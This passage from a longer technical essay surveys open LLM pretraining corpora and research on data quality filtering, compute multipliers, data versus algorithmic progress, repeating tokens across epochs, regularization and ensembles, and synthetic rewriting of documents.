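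Dolma 3, the 5.9-trillion-token corpus behind the Olmo 3 models, also combines web pages with PDFs that the Allen Institute for AI collected itself instead of taking from Common Crawl. In 2026 the K2 Team moved further from Common Crawl by publishing trillions of tokens of model-written text.

Most of this work has been on English, but the methods are spreading to other languages. Ultra-FineWeb, another filtered selection, has a trillion English tokens and 120 billion Chinese ones, according to *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025). Hugging Face's FineWeb2 adapts the FineWeb pipeline to other languages and sets separate cut-offs for each. Models trained on FinePDFs did better than those trained on FineWeb2 in every language tested except Russian. For the educational version of FinePDFs, the team extended the classifier to 70 languages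 and kept the top tenth of documents in each, so that Czech documents were not ranked against English ones. But even this large collection had too little educational text in Arabic or Chinese for a 99-billion-token test run.

### Quality against quantity

The filters behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline raise scores by discarding about 90 percent of the text they start with. This is no problem for a run of a few hundred billion tokens, but it matters in a run of 15 trillion. The shortage is worse than the published sizes suggest, because both corpora still contain many copies of the same pages from different snapshots. Su and colleagues estimated how much would remain after removing near-duplicates throughout:

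| Corpus | Published size | Human-written tokens without near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 0.2 trillion |
| FineWeb-Edu, lower cut-off | 5.4 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | 1.0 trillion |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 trillion | 4.4 trillion |

A 15-trillion-token run on DCLM-Baseline alone would use the same text about 15 times, and the benefit of repetition falls noticeably after about four passes.

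Su and colleagues built Nemotron-CC to keep more text without giving up the gains in quality. They noticed that existing classifiers often disagree. Of the pages in one snapshot that either the FineWeb-Edu or the DCLM classifier rated highly, only 10 percent got a high rating from both. The team therefore scored every page with three classifiers and used the highest score. This raised the share of text that counted as high quality to 25 percent, compared with 8 to 14 percent for any single classifier, with no loss in average test scores.

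They also stopped applying the simple rules to pages that the classifiers rated highly, because the rules had been removing 18 percent of the best text. This raised the MMLU score by two points. Finally, a language model rewrote some of the pages, and these rewrites supplied 1.9 trillion of the corpus's 6.3 trillion tokens.

In a training run of one trillion tokens, the complete Nemotron-CC corpus performed about as well as DCLM-Baseline, and it has four times as much distinct human text. Su and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3 percent on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, also trained on 15 trillion tokens, scored 65.3. Its average lead across ten tests was only half a point. The two models' training data also differed in other sources, so the result shows that Nemotron-CC is suitable for long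 runs but not exactly how much it contributed.

The best balance between quality and quantity changes with the size of the training run. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, studied this with more than 2,000 models, from 100 million to 8 billion parameters. They prepared 23 versions of text from Common Crawl, 14 filtered or deduplicated and nine containing text rewritten by a model. For each version they fitted the Chinchilla formula for loss, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

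Earlier work had found that changes to a model's design mostly affect the constants A and B, but changes to the data also affected the exponents α and β, which determine how the need for data grows with compute. In one series of filters, the best amount of training data grew with compute to the power 0.52 after the first filter, and to the power 0.69 after further filters and the removal of exact copies. With a hundred times the compute, a developer would want about 11 times as much data after the first filter and 24 times as much after the full series. Cleaning a corpus can therefore make a shortage worse in two ways, by removing text and by making additional text more useful.

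The fitted curves often cross, so the corpus that gives the lowest loss in a small run may not do so in a larger one. This limits what we can conclude from the small experiments behind FineWeb and FinePDFs. Ardalani and colleagues also found that mixing rewritten and original text worked better than using either alone, although the best proportions changed with scale.

Their most striking projection is that removing exact copies, which left 83 percent of the text, cut the compute needed for a given loss a hundredfold. But the projected curves extend to 10^35 operations, while training the study's largest model on its largest dataset would take only about 10^22. The reported savings are also inconsistent. According to the paper, training on text with near-copies removed as well takes ten times less compute than training on text with only exact copies removed. The total saving should then be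 a factor of 1,000, but the paper gives 300. The experiments are good evidence that deduplication helps, but they don't establish the hundredfold saving.

Mohri and colleagues studied filtering under the assumption that compute is unlimited and only data is scarce. They took random samples of Common Crawl, filtered them in five ways, and trained models for many passes over the filtered and unfiltered versions. With the smallest sample, of 670 million tokens, models with 330 million or more parameters eventually reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. A model with 15 million parameters never did better on the unfiltered text than on the text from the looser filters. The larger models even benefited from extra pages whose words the team had shuffled. Shuffling a sentence such as "The capital of France is Paris" still leaves "France" and "Paris"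 near each other.

The team projects that, for the full 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered text would start to beat training on text filtered by a standard set of rules at about 10^30 operations, roughly 2,000 times the largest training run they cite, so filtering will remain worthwhile for some time. But the result suggests that the best filter becomes looser as compute outgrows the supply of text. Villalobos and colleagues' estimate that 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text is usable would then be too low for future models, which could learn something from pages that developers now throw away.

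### Do the filters select for exams?

Critics object that if test scores define quality, classifiers will select text that resembles exam material. A corpus could then produce high scores while losing dialects, unfashionable subjects and specialist knowledge that no test covers.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, trained classifiers with six different sets of example texts. Using ARC-Easy, a collection of school science questions, as the example set led to the best scores on ARC-Easy itself. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu contains more about education and history than FineWeb, and less about business, entertainment and travel. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting text from Wikipedia and scientific papers, but worse on Reddit posts and on tweets in African American English.

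The instructions for scoring pages can also lower the scores of difficult material. FineWeb-Edu asked Llama 3 to focus on school-level knowledge, because the model would otherwise have favoured highly technical pages. FinePDFs used a version of these instructions that reserves the top score for text "devoid of any non-educational or complex content". A careful report on a rare bee parasite could lose points for being too advanced.

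Style also affects the scores. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages to look like Wikipedia articles while keeping the same information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6 percent of the pages went from rejected to accepted. People who rated 100 documents using the same criteria scored them an average of 0.77 points lower than the language model did, although the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed a lot.

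There is evidence that these classifiers do more than find pages containing the test questions. When Li and colleagues removed passages that matched MMLU questions from DCLM-Baseline and trained a new model, its MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7 percent. The classifiers' preference for clear style may also be justified, because presentation seems to affect how much a model learns. When Su and colleagues rewrote low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia, the resulting model's average score rose by 1.5 points.

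Nait Saada and colleagues also found that making a classifier's filter stricter usually raised the model's test scores but often made the model worse at predicting the classifier's example texts. In some cases, training on the selected pages gave better results than training on the examples. A classifier ranks a page by how likely it would be among the examples, divided by how likely it would be on the ordinary web, so a page can score highly mainly because it is unlike typical web clutter.

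This explains why the filters work, but text in a dialect is still lost if the classifier misclassifies it as clutter. Some teams reduce this loss by also releasing less strictly filtered data. Hugging Face published a lightly filtered version of FinePDFs alongside the strict educational selection, and Nemotron-CC includes pages from every quality level, labelled so developers can choose their own mixture.

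Better tests would help too. Hugging Face converted some multiple-choice questions into open ones and had a language model mark the answers. These marks and the usual scores agreed on which of two corpora was better in 87 to 92 percent of cases, so the advantage of a good corpus does not depend much on the multiple-choice format. But the questions still came from the same collections, which barely test how well a model understands a dialect or a rare trade.

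## How much better open corpora have become since 2019

Training data improved after 2019, but developers also changed their model designs, found better training methods and spent far more on computing power. Studies of AI progress usually measure the growth in compute and call the rest of the improvement "algorithmic progress". In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that most of this "algorithmic progress" came from better data.

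### The claim that algorithmic progress is data progress

Millidge writes that Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, is far better than Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, even though the two have practically the same architecture and training setup. Millidge credits Qwen3's datasets, which are larger and contain a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions, close to the tasks people use to judge models. Millidge also says that two changes to training methods, reinforcement learning with checkable answers and mid-training, had a massive effect. Both depend on having the right data.

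Part of the measured progress may just be a closer match between training data and tests. Millidge likens newer models to a child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth. That child will easily beat an equally gifted child with no schooling, but only on what the exam covers. Llama 2 may well know more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that.

Millidge relied on experience in the field rather than measurements, and proposed testing the claim by training a 2022 model design and a 2025 one, each once on 2022 data and once on 2025 data, with the same compute each time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls Millidge's case the best one for this position but is not convinced that better data can explain all of the gains.

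### How to read a compute multiplier

Improvements in data and models are usually compared using the compute multiplier, the factor by which a change reduces the compute needed to reach the same result. In a simple example from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an innovation that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss has a multiplier of 2.

Suppose a team trains models on an old and a new corpus with three compute budgets and gets these test scores (the numbers are invented):

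| Training compute (operations) | Score with old corpus | Score with new corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 35 | 36 |
| 10^18 | 40 | 42 |
| 10^19 | 45 | 48 |

A model trained on the old corpus with 10^19 operations scores 45. With the new corpus, a model scores 42 at 10^18 operations and 48 at 10^19, so it would reach 45 about halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, at 10^18.5 operations. The multiplier is 10^19 divided by 10^18.5, or about 3.2. On a chart with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, this is the horizontal distance between the two curves at a score of 45.

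The multiplier is only 2.2 when measured from the old corpus's score of 40, because the new corpus's curve is steeper and the gap grows with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the multiplier as a function of compute. Small errors in the scores also change the multiplier a lot. If luck had raised all the new corpus's scores by one point, the true multiplier at 10^19 operations would be 2.2, not 3.2. If one curve never reaches the other's score, researchers have to extend it beyond the last measurement, as *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) does when comparing methods of adjusting a model's parameters.

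### Seven model recipes and seven corpora

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, and Jerry Han published a version of Millidge's experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one open model recipe (an architecture and its training settings) and one public corpus. The recipes run from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The corpora run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb, text that classifiers selected from a crawl of the whole web.

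Patel and Han trained models with five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 operations. At each budget they tried several splits between parameters and tokens, and kept the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same corpus. Loss can't show which corpus is better, because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. Patel and Han therefore compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They trained at least three models for each point on the curves.

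| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Compute multiplier over six years |
|---|---|---|
| New corpus | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| New model recipe | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Both | 1.57 | about 15 |

The new corpus saved about three times as much compute as the new recipe. Because these savings should multiply, it is fairer to divide the credit in proportion to their logarithms, which gives the data about two thirds.

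The two researchers also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus once each, with 3.16 × 10^18 operations. They could explain 88 percent of the variance in scores by adding a fixed number of points for each recipe to a fixed number for each corpus. The rest came from chance and from recipes that suited some corpora better than others. Better data therefore helped old and new recipes by similar amounts.

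The compute savings from the new corpus and the new recipe overlap, however. If they were independent, together they would give a multiplier of 12.0 × 3.7, or 44, but the yearly gain of 1.57 compounds to only about 15. The new recipe therefore reduced compute by only a further factor of about 1.25 once the new corpus was in place, while the new corpus reduced it by a further factor of about 4 once the new recipe was in place. Data contributed more in either order, but its factor of 12 applies to a 2019 recipe. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap between changes to models. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9.

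The Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection, broke the upward trend by scoring well below the much smaller OpenWebText. It combines 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, patents, court opinions and parliamentary debates. Its makers wanted variety more than strict filtering, and most of these sources do little to prepare a model for simple questions in everyday English. The Pile's size didn't help either, because OpenWebText already has enough text for a run of 10^19 operations without repetition. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, such a run trains a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Patel and Han expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs. They had to extrapolate to get the Pile's multiplier, so the size of its deficit is uncertain.

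### Would larger models gain as much?

A training run of 10^26 operations, more than most Claude models released in 2026 needed, would be ten million times larger than the largest in this experiment. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less at such scales, because small models waste some of their limited capacity on junk while large ones can learn from almost any text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so long training runs repeat it more often.

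Other studies give this idea some support. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked pages by how closely they resemble test material and looked for the best share to keep. For one collection of web pages, the fitted formula puts that share at the top 2.7 percent for a training run of 10^19 operations and the top 10 percent for 10^23. For Nemotron-CC, the prediction at 10^23 is the top 30 percent. However, Nait Saada and colleagues varied the cut-off of an ordinary quality classifier and saw no clear trend once they allowed for noise. They suspect the other result depends on extrapolation.

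Mohri and colleagues, who found that unfiltered text eventually outperforms filtered text when compute is plentiful, also measured how long this takes. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook filtered text after about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, and after about ten passes over a sample of 10 billion. Filtering therefore helps for longer when there is more text to choose from, unless the model grows as well.

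*OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* (Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues, 2025), the largest controlled comparison of open corpora so far, found that the gaps in scores between corpora grew with model size. It trained models with 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters on eight corpora using the same procedure, with 300 billion tokens for the main comparison and a trillion for the three best corpora. The largest run used about 10^22 operations, a thousand times more than Patel and Han's largest. Nemotron-CC-HQ, the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, came first, followed by DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. But a larger gap in scores does not necessarily mean a larger compute multiplier, and 1.7 billion parameters is still small.

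An updated version, *open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2026), has nine corpora in its main comparison and the same top three. Much of the difference between them comes from two of the eleven tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, which asks multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. These are the scores of models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens:

| Corpus | All eleven tests | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | Other nine tests |
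|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 67 | 52 | 60 | 69 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64 | 40 | 47 | 68 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 60 | 32 | 23 | 67 |

Nemotron-CC-HQ leads FineWeb-Edu by seven points on all the tests but by only two on the other nine. It includes many model-written questions and answers, which teach a model how to handle multiple choice. The advantage is still useful, but it fits Millidge's point about training that resembles the exam. In the most impressive result of the comparison, the Nemotron-CC-HQ model used an eleventh of the compute to match Hugging Face's SmolLM2, a model of the same size trained on 11 trillion tokens. The two models also differ in their tokenizers and training methods, so the result can't be credited to the corpus alone.

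The comparison also shows how much the training procedure matters. Hugging Face's earlier models with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 50.6 when trained on C4, from 2019, and 54.1 when trained on FineWeb-Edu, from 2024. Models trained on the same corpora with the open-sci-ref procedure averaged 54.8 and 56.7, using slightly less compute. Changing the corpus added 1.9 to 3.5 points, while changing the procedure added 2.6 to 4.2. This suggests that careful tuning can raise scores as much as five years of improvements in data. Patel and Han acknowledge that they could tune each recipe in their experiment only a little, so their error bars understate the uncertainty about model improvements.

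The ranking of corpora can change with model size too. MixtureVitae, a corpus made mostly of text whose licences permit reuse, also contains mathematics, code and instructions, many of them synthetic. It ranked eighth of nine corpora for the smallest models and fourth for the largest, so a team that tested it only on small models would have rejected it.

Patel and Han note that their choice of corpora also matters. They used Ultra-FineWeb for 2025, but DCLM-Baseline, released a year earlier, did better in *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026). That study trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and tested them on 18 benchmarks. Darwin-CC, a new corpus with cleaning methods designed by an AI system, came first with an average of 44.1. DCLM-Baseline was second with 42.4, ahead of both Ultra-FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. The team that built Darwin-CC also ran the comparison, so an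 independent test would be more convincing.

### Data against algorithms

The estimate that Millidge was arguing against comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The study used results from 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, for a total reduction of roughly 22,000-fold. It attributed a factor of 7.2 to the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, but did not measure the effect of better data separately.

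Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the source of the 22,000. They trained small models with and without particular innovations and projected the results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the amount that the trend among notable models gives for 2023. This accounts for a factor of about 3,360:

- replacing the older LSTM architecture with transformers contributes a factor of 352;
- switching from Kaplan's advice on model size to the Chinchilla balance contributes 3.7;
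- the other innovations together contribute 2.6.

A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained, and better data could be part of it.

Changes to models explain nearly everything here, which is compatible with Patel and Han's results because the two experiments cover different changes. Patel and Han start with GPT-2, which is already a transformer, and give every recipe the best split between parameters and tokens, so their experiment leaves out the two largest items on the list. For the remaining model changes, they found a factor of 3.7, close to Gundlach and colleagues' 2.6. The transformer probably explains most of the efficiency gains since 2012, but better data may well have contributed more than model recipes since 2019.

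The two studies disagree more about data. Gundlach and colleagues put its contribution at no more than a factor of 3, which they consider highly uncertain because they did no experiments on it. They rely on the DataComp-LM study, in which most older web corpora were within a factor of 3 of each other at 10^20 to 10^22 operations. But DataComp-LM also claimed a tenfold gain for its own corpus, DCLM-Baseline, which is close to Patel and Han's factor of 12. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on C4 and compared them by loss, so their experiments could not detect a benefit from changing the corpus.

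Estimates of how much models have improved also rely on small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute, but none of their models had more than 29 million parameters. Changing the assumed rate of that growth by 25 percent can move their total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as about 36,000. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review which found that the largest algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and test, so small experiments like Patel and Han's could miss them. Many recent changes to models keep huge training runs stable or make better use of thousands of chips, and these have little effect on a model that fits on a few.

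An informal estimate gives a similar split to Patel and Han's. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy, matches its performance for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests dividing this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 8 for better data, 5 for better learning algorithms and 2.5 for more efficient software. These are guesses, but they make a factor of about ten for data plausible for a model of GPT-2's quality.

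Estimates of recent progress are much higher than Patel and Han's combined gain of 1.57× a year. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16× to 60× a year. Both figures include post-training, which Patel and Han left out, along with synthetic text and data from paid experts. Patel and Han's experiment tests only the part of Millidge's claim about open pretraining corpora, so it cannot show whether expert data drives progress.

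### Why selecting from the same crawl must bring smaller gains

Most of the newer corpora in these comparisons are selections from Common Crawl. Better selection can raise the average quality of the text a model sees, but only until the filter ranks pages as well as possible for a given model and set of tests. Some past gains also came from correcting mistakes, such as leaving menus in the text, and a team can correct each mistake only once. To keep up a 1.51-fold yearly gain, developers would need another 12-fold gain over the next six years, mostly from the same pages.

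Longer training runs also leave developers less room to choose their text. The crawl that Reflection used for Beam contained 53 trillion tokens after the company removed near-copies. If a developer trains only on this text and uses each page up to four times, after which repetition helps less, the crawl can supply at most 212 trillion training tokens. The smallest share of the crawl the developer can use is therefore the length of the run in tokens divided by 212 trillion.

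| Length of training run | Smallest share of the crawl needed |
|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens | 0.5 percent |
| 15 trillion tokens | 7 percent |
| 50 trillion tokens | 24 percent |
| 180 trillion tokens | 85 percent |

A developer training on a trillion tokens can use only the best pages. A heavily overtrained frontier model might need 180 trillion tokens, in which case even a perfect filter could discard only 15 percent of the text. The remaining text would be close in average quality to the whole crawl, so good filtering would make little difference.

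Automation may speed up the search for the remaining gains from data selection, but the text to choose from would stay the same. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that choosing data suits automated researchers because they can try a change, train a model and check its scores. The system that designed Darwin-CC's cleaning methods is an early example of this automation.

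## Getting more from a fixed corpus by repeating and rewriting it

A developer who has already chosen the best available pages can get more from them by training on them several times, or by rewriting them with a language model and training on the new versions too. Both methods use extra compute in place of new human text. They also affect forecasts of when text will run out, since Villalobos and colleagues counted each good page three to five times to allow for repetition.

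### What a repeated token is worth

In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues published a formula for the value of repeated text, which became the standard reference. They assumed that each pass over a text is worth a little less than the pass before. Lovelace and colleagues restate the formula, which is equivalent to this:

D′ = U × [1 + r × (1 − e^(−(k − 1)/r))]

U is the number of different tokens in the corpus, k is the number of epochs (full passes), and D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would be worth as much. The constant r sets how quickly repetition loses its value, and Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments put it at about 15.4. For a corpus of 1 trillion tokens:

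- After 4 epochs, D′ = 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)) = 3.7 trillion.
- After 40 epochs, D′ = 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−39/15.4)) = 15.2 trillion.

Four epochs on a corpus of 1 trillion tokens are therefore almost as good as training on 4 trillion fresh tokens. Forty epochs use as much compute as training on 40 trillion tokens, but are only as useful as 15 trillion fresh ones. With any number of epochs, the equivalent never exceeds 16.4 trillion. The common advice to repeat text about four times comes from this work.

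In this formula, more repetition always helps at least slightly, but in practice too much can cause overfitting, where a model memorises the wording of its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. According to Kim and colleagues, Muennighoff's team knew about this and removed most of the overfitted models before fitting the formula.

Lovelace and colleagues replaced the formula in May 2026 with one that allows for harm. They start from the Chinchilla formula, count repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and add a penalty:

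L = E + A/N^α + B/(kU)^β + P × (k − 1) × N/U

N is the number of parameters, and P is a constant that measures how badly a given training method overfits. The penalty doubles if the model has twice as many parameters, and halves if the corpus has twice as many different tokens. The team fitted the formula to hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs. A longer version with four constants fits even better, and in that version each extra epoch increases the penalty by more than the last.

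The new formula changes how a developer should use compute when text is scarce. Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that each formula predicted would be best for 500 million tokens and a budget of 2 × 10^19 operations. They compared the models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

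| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

With a fixed corpus and plenty of compute, a larger model trained for fewer epochs was clearly better.

### How many times to repeat

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repetition directly instead of inferring it from a fitted formula. For each repeated run, they looked up how much fresh text a model of the same size would need to reach the same loss in one pass. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. Tokens in later epochs were worth less, especially for larger models. For a model with about a billion parameters, training four times on a billion tokens was worth about 2.8 billion fresh tokens, compared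 with the 3.7 billion given by the 2023 formula.

They also found the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, on average. It is roughly

k = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

where D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats. This gives five or six epochs at the balanced ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300 tokens per parameter. If the repeated tokens are worth half, five epochs count as three and ten epochs count as five and a half. These numbers fit well with the three to five that Villalobos and colleagues assumed, although the models were small and Chai and Xiong trained them without any protection against overfitting.

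Their experiments also explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models need fewer epochs. Larger models need fewer only when the corpus doesn't grow with them. On a fixed corpus of a billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the corpus grew in proportion to the model, the best number for ordinary web text stayed at about 4.

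The harm from repetition also depends on the type of text and the timing of the repeats. A small model trained for 16 passes over computer code was clearly worse by the end than at its best, while the same model trained for 16 passes over books did not get worse. Repetition did far more harm when the model was trained on each part of the corpus many times in a row than when it went through the whole corpus before starting again.

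The best number of repeats for a small model may not be the best for a large one. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) trained models on a mixture of 80 percent scarce text and 20 percent ordinary web text. On the mathematical corpus Proof-Pile-2, a model with 50 million parameters did better with 16 repeats than with 8. At 520 million parameters, the loss was about 0.5 lower with 8 repeats than with 16, and training took half as many tokens. They suggest training several small models, tracking how the results change with size, and choosing three repeat counts to test on the large model. On medical and legal text, those three included the best of the seven counts tested each time.

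Scarce text can be repeated more times when it makes up only a small part of the training data. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 experiments at Apple, many of which combined a little German text with an unlimited supply of English. The best results came from repeating the German text up to 15 or 20 times. In one set of experiments with 50 million German tokens, the best share of German was between 2 and 10 percent, far below Wang and Kanamori's 80 percent, so the model saw mostly fresh text between repeats. This is encouraging for developers who work with languages that have little text online, or who want to add a small, valuable dataset to a large crawl.

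Repetition still hurts performance here, which a looser filter can avoid. Sedova and colleagues compared the top 1 percent of web pages, as ranked by a quality classifier, with a larger set from the top 10 percent. After 30 billion training tokens, the best model using the larger set had a lower loss on high-quality text, at 2.33 compared with 2.80 for repeating the narrow set.

### Regularization and ensembles

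Developers can also reduce the harm from repetition by changing the training method to include regularization, a group of techniques that discourage a model from memorising. The most common one, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so a parameter stays large only if the training text keeps pushing it away from zero.

Most developers set weight decay to 0.1. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it to 1.0 cut the overfitting constant P by about 70 percent. Strong weight decay makes a model slightly worse if it is trained on each text only once, so it helps only when text is scarce and compute is plentiful. With 250 million tokens and 10^19 operations, strong weight decay lowered the best perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3.

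Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens if compute were unlimited. With ordinary weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, but when they used weight decay up to about 30 times higher, the loss kept falling as the models grew. They then trained several models on the same text, each with a different random starting point and document order, and averaged their predictions. This ensemble did better than a single model with the same total number of parameters once that total was large enough.

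They measured each gain by how much text the ordinary method would need to reach the same loss:

| Method | Text saved by the best models trained | Text saved by infinitely large models (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 2.09 times | 2.29 times |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.75 times | 5.17 times |

The middle column is more reliable, because the last one depends on several layers of extrapolation. Kim and colleagues' projections suggest that the savings would stay the same for larger corpora, but their largest corpus had only 1.6 billion tokens.

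On 200 million tokens, training the best ensemble for even eight epochs takes over 5,000 times as much compute as training the balanced model once. The ensemble had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, while the balanced model has 10 million parameters. The same ratio would require more than 10^29 operations for a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, about what Reflection had left after filtering its English web crawl. That is hundreds of times more than the largest known training run used. Frontier developers could use strong weight decay now, but they have enough compute for only a small part of the ensemble gain.

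Running an ensemble also takes a lot of compute, since every model in it has to process every token. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute by distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. They generated text with an ensemble of eight models and trained a single model on a mixture of this text and the original corpus. The single model was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83 percent of the improvement from ensembling.

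Their methods also worked on a realistic task. They continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematics, and an ensemble of eight such models scored 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2 percent. Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but the comparison favors the ensemble. About four of the ten points it gained over the standard method came from updating the parameters after smaller batches of text, which was not done for the model trained on 73 billion tokens.

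Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added another kind of regularization in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. Their models predict the next token twice, once from the normal text and once from a copy with some earlier words hidden at random, which makes it harder to rely on memorised phrases. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

In the same study, Xu and colleagues found that strong weight decay removed the apparent advantage of diffusion language models on repeated text. These models learn by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, and they had seemed to learn much more from repetition than ordinary models. With the usual weight decay, Xu and colleagues also saw this advantage, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42,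 respectively. Any new method for scarce data can look impressive if researchers compare it with a badly regularized model.

### Rewriting documents

To rewrite a document, a developer gives it to a language model with an instruction, such as "turn this into a tutorial". The beekeeping club's article on how honeybees survive the winter could become a list of questions and answers, or a table of winter dangers and how bees cope with each. The facts stay the same, but the model being trained has to predict them in different sentences and a different order. Nemotron-CC contains many rewrites like these.

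Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, asked what share of the training data should be rewrites, and counted the cost of producing them. Each rewritten token adds about 4M operations, where M is the number of parameters in the rewriter, because the rewriter reads roughly one token of the original for each token it writes. If a share s of the D training tokens are rewrites, total compute is

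C = 6ND + 4MsD

For a fixed budget, more rewriting therefore leaves less compute for training.

In the first experiment, human text was plentiful. The researchers used FineWeb-Edu and rewrites of it by SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face. They trained small models with eleven shares of rewrites, from 0 to 100 percent, and fitted a formula to the results. The best share for general text was under 10 percent at a training budget of 3 × 10^18 operations, and the formula predicted 32 percent at 10^22. They then trained four 22-billion-parameter models at the larger budget, with 0, 32, 50 and 100 percent rewrites, and the 32 percent model was the best.

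They scored the models in bits per byte, a form of the loss that does not depend on how a tokenizer splits the text. Lower is better. These are some of their results:

| Test text | No rewrites | 32 percent rewrites | The rewriter itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| Web pages (C4) | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Reddit | 1.089 | 1.022 | 1.001 |
| Computer code | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
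| Average of 16 sources | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

The model trained partly on rewrites beat its rewriter on 10 of the 16 sources, with a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. This result is evidence against a projection that Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis made earlier in 2026, that paraphrased text would stop helping models with more than 7 billion parameters. But the average improvement overstates the benefit for ordinary prose, because a third of it came from computer code alone. Scores on Wikipedia improved only slightly, and scores on C4 did not improve.

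The second experiment more closely resembles the position of a leading developer, who has run short of text and has no stronger model to help. Roberts and colleagues limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They trained a rewriter the same size as the final model on this text, then used 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model to teach it to follow rewriting instructions.

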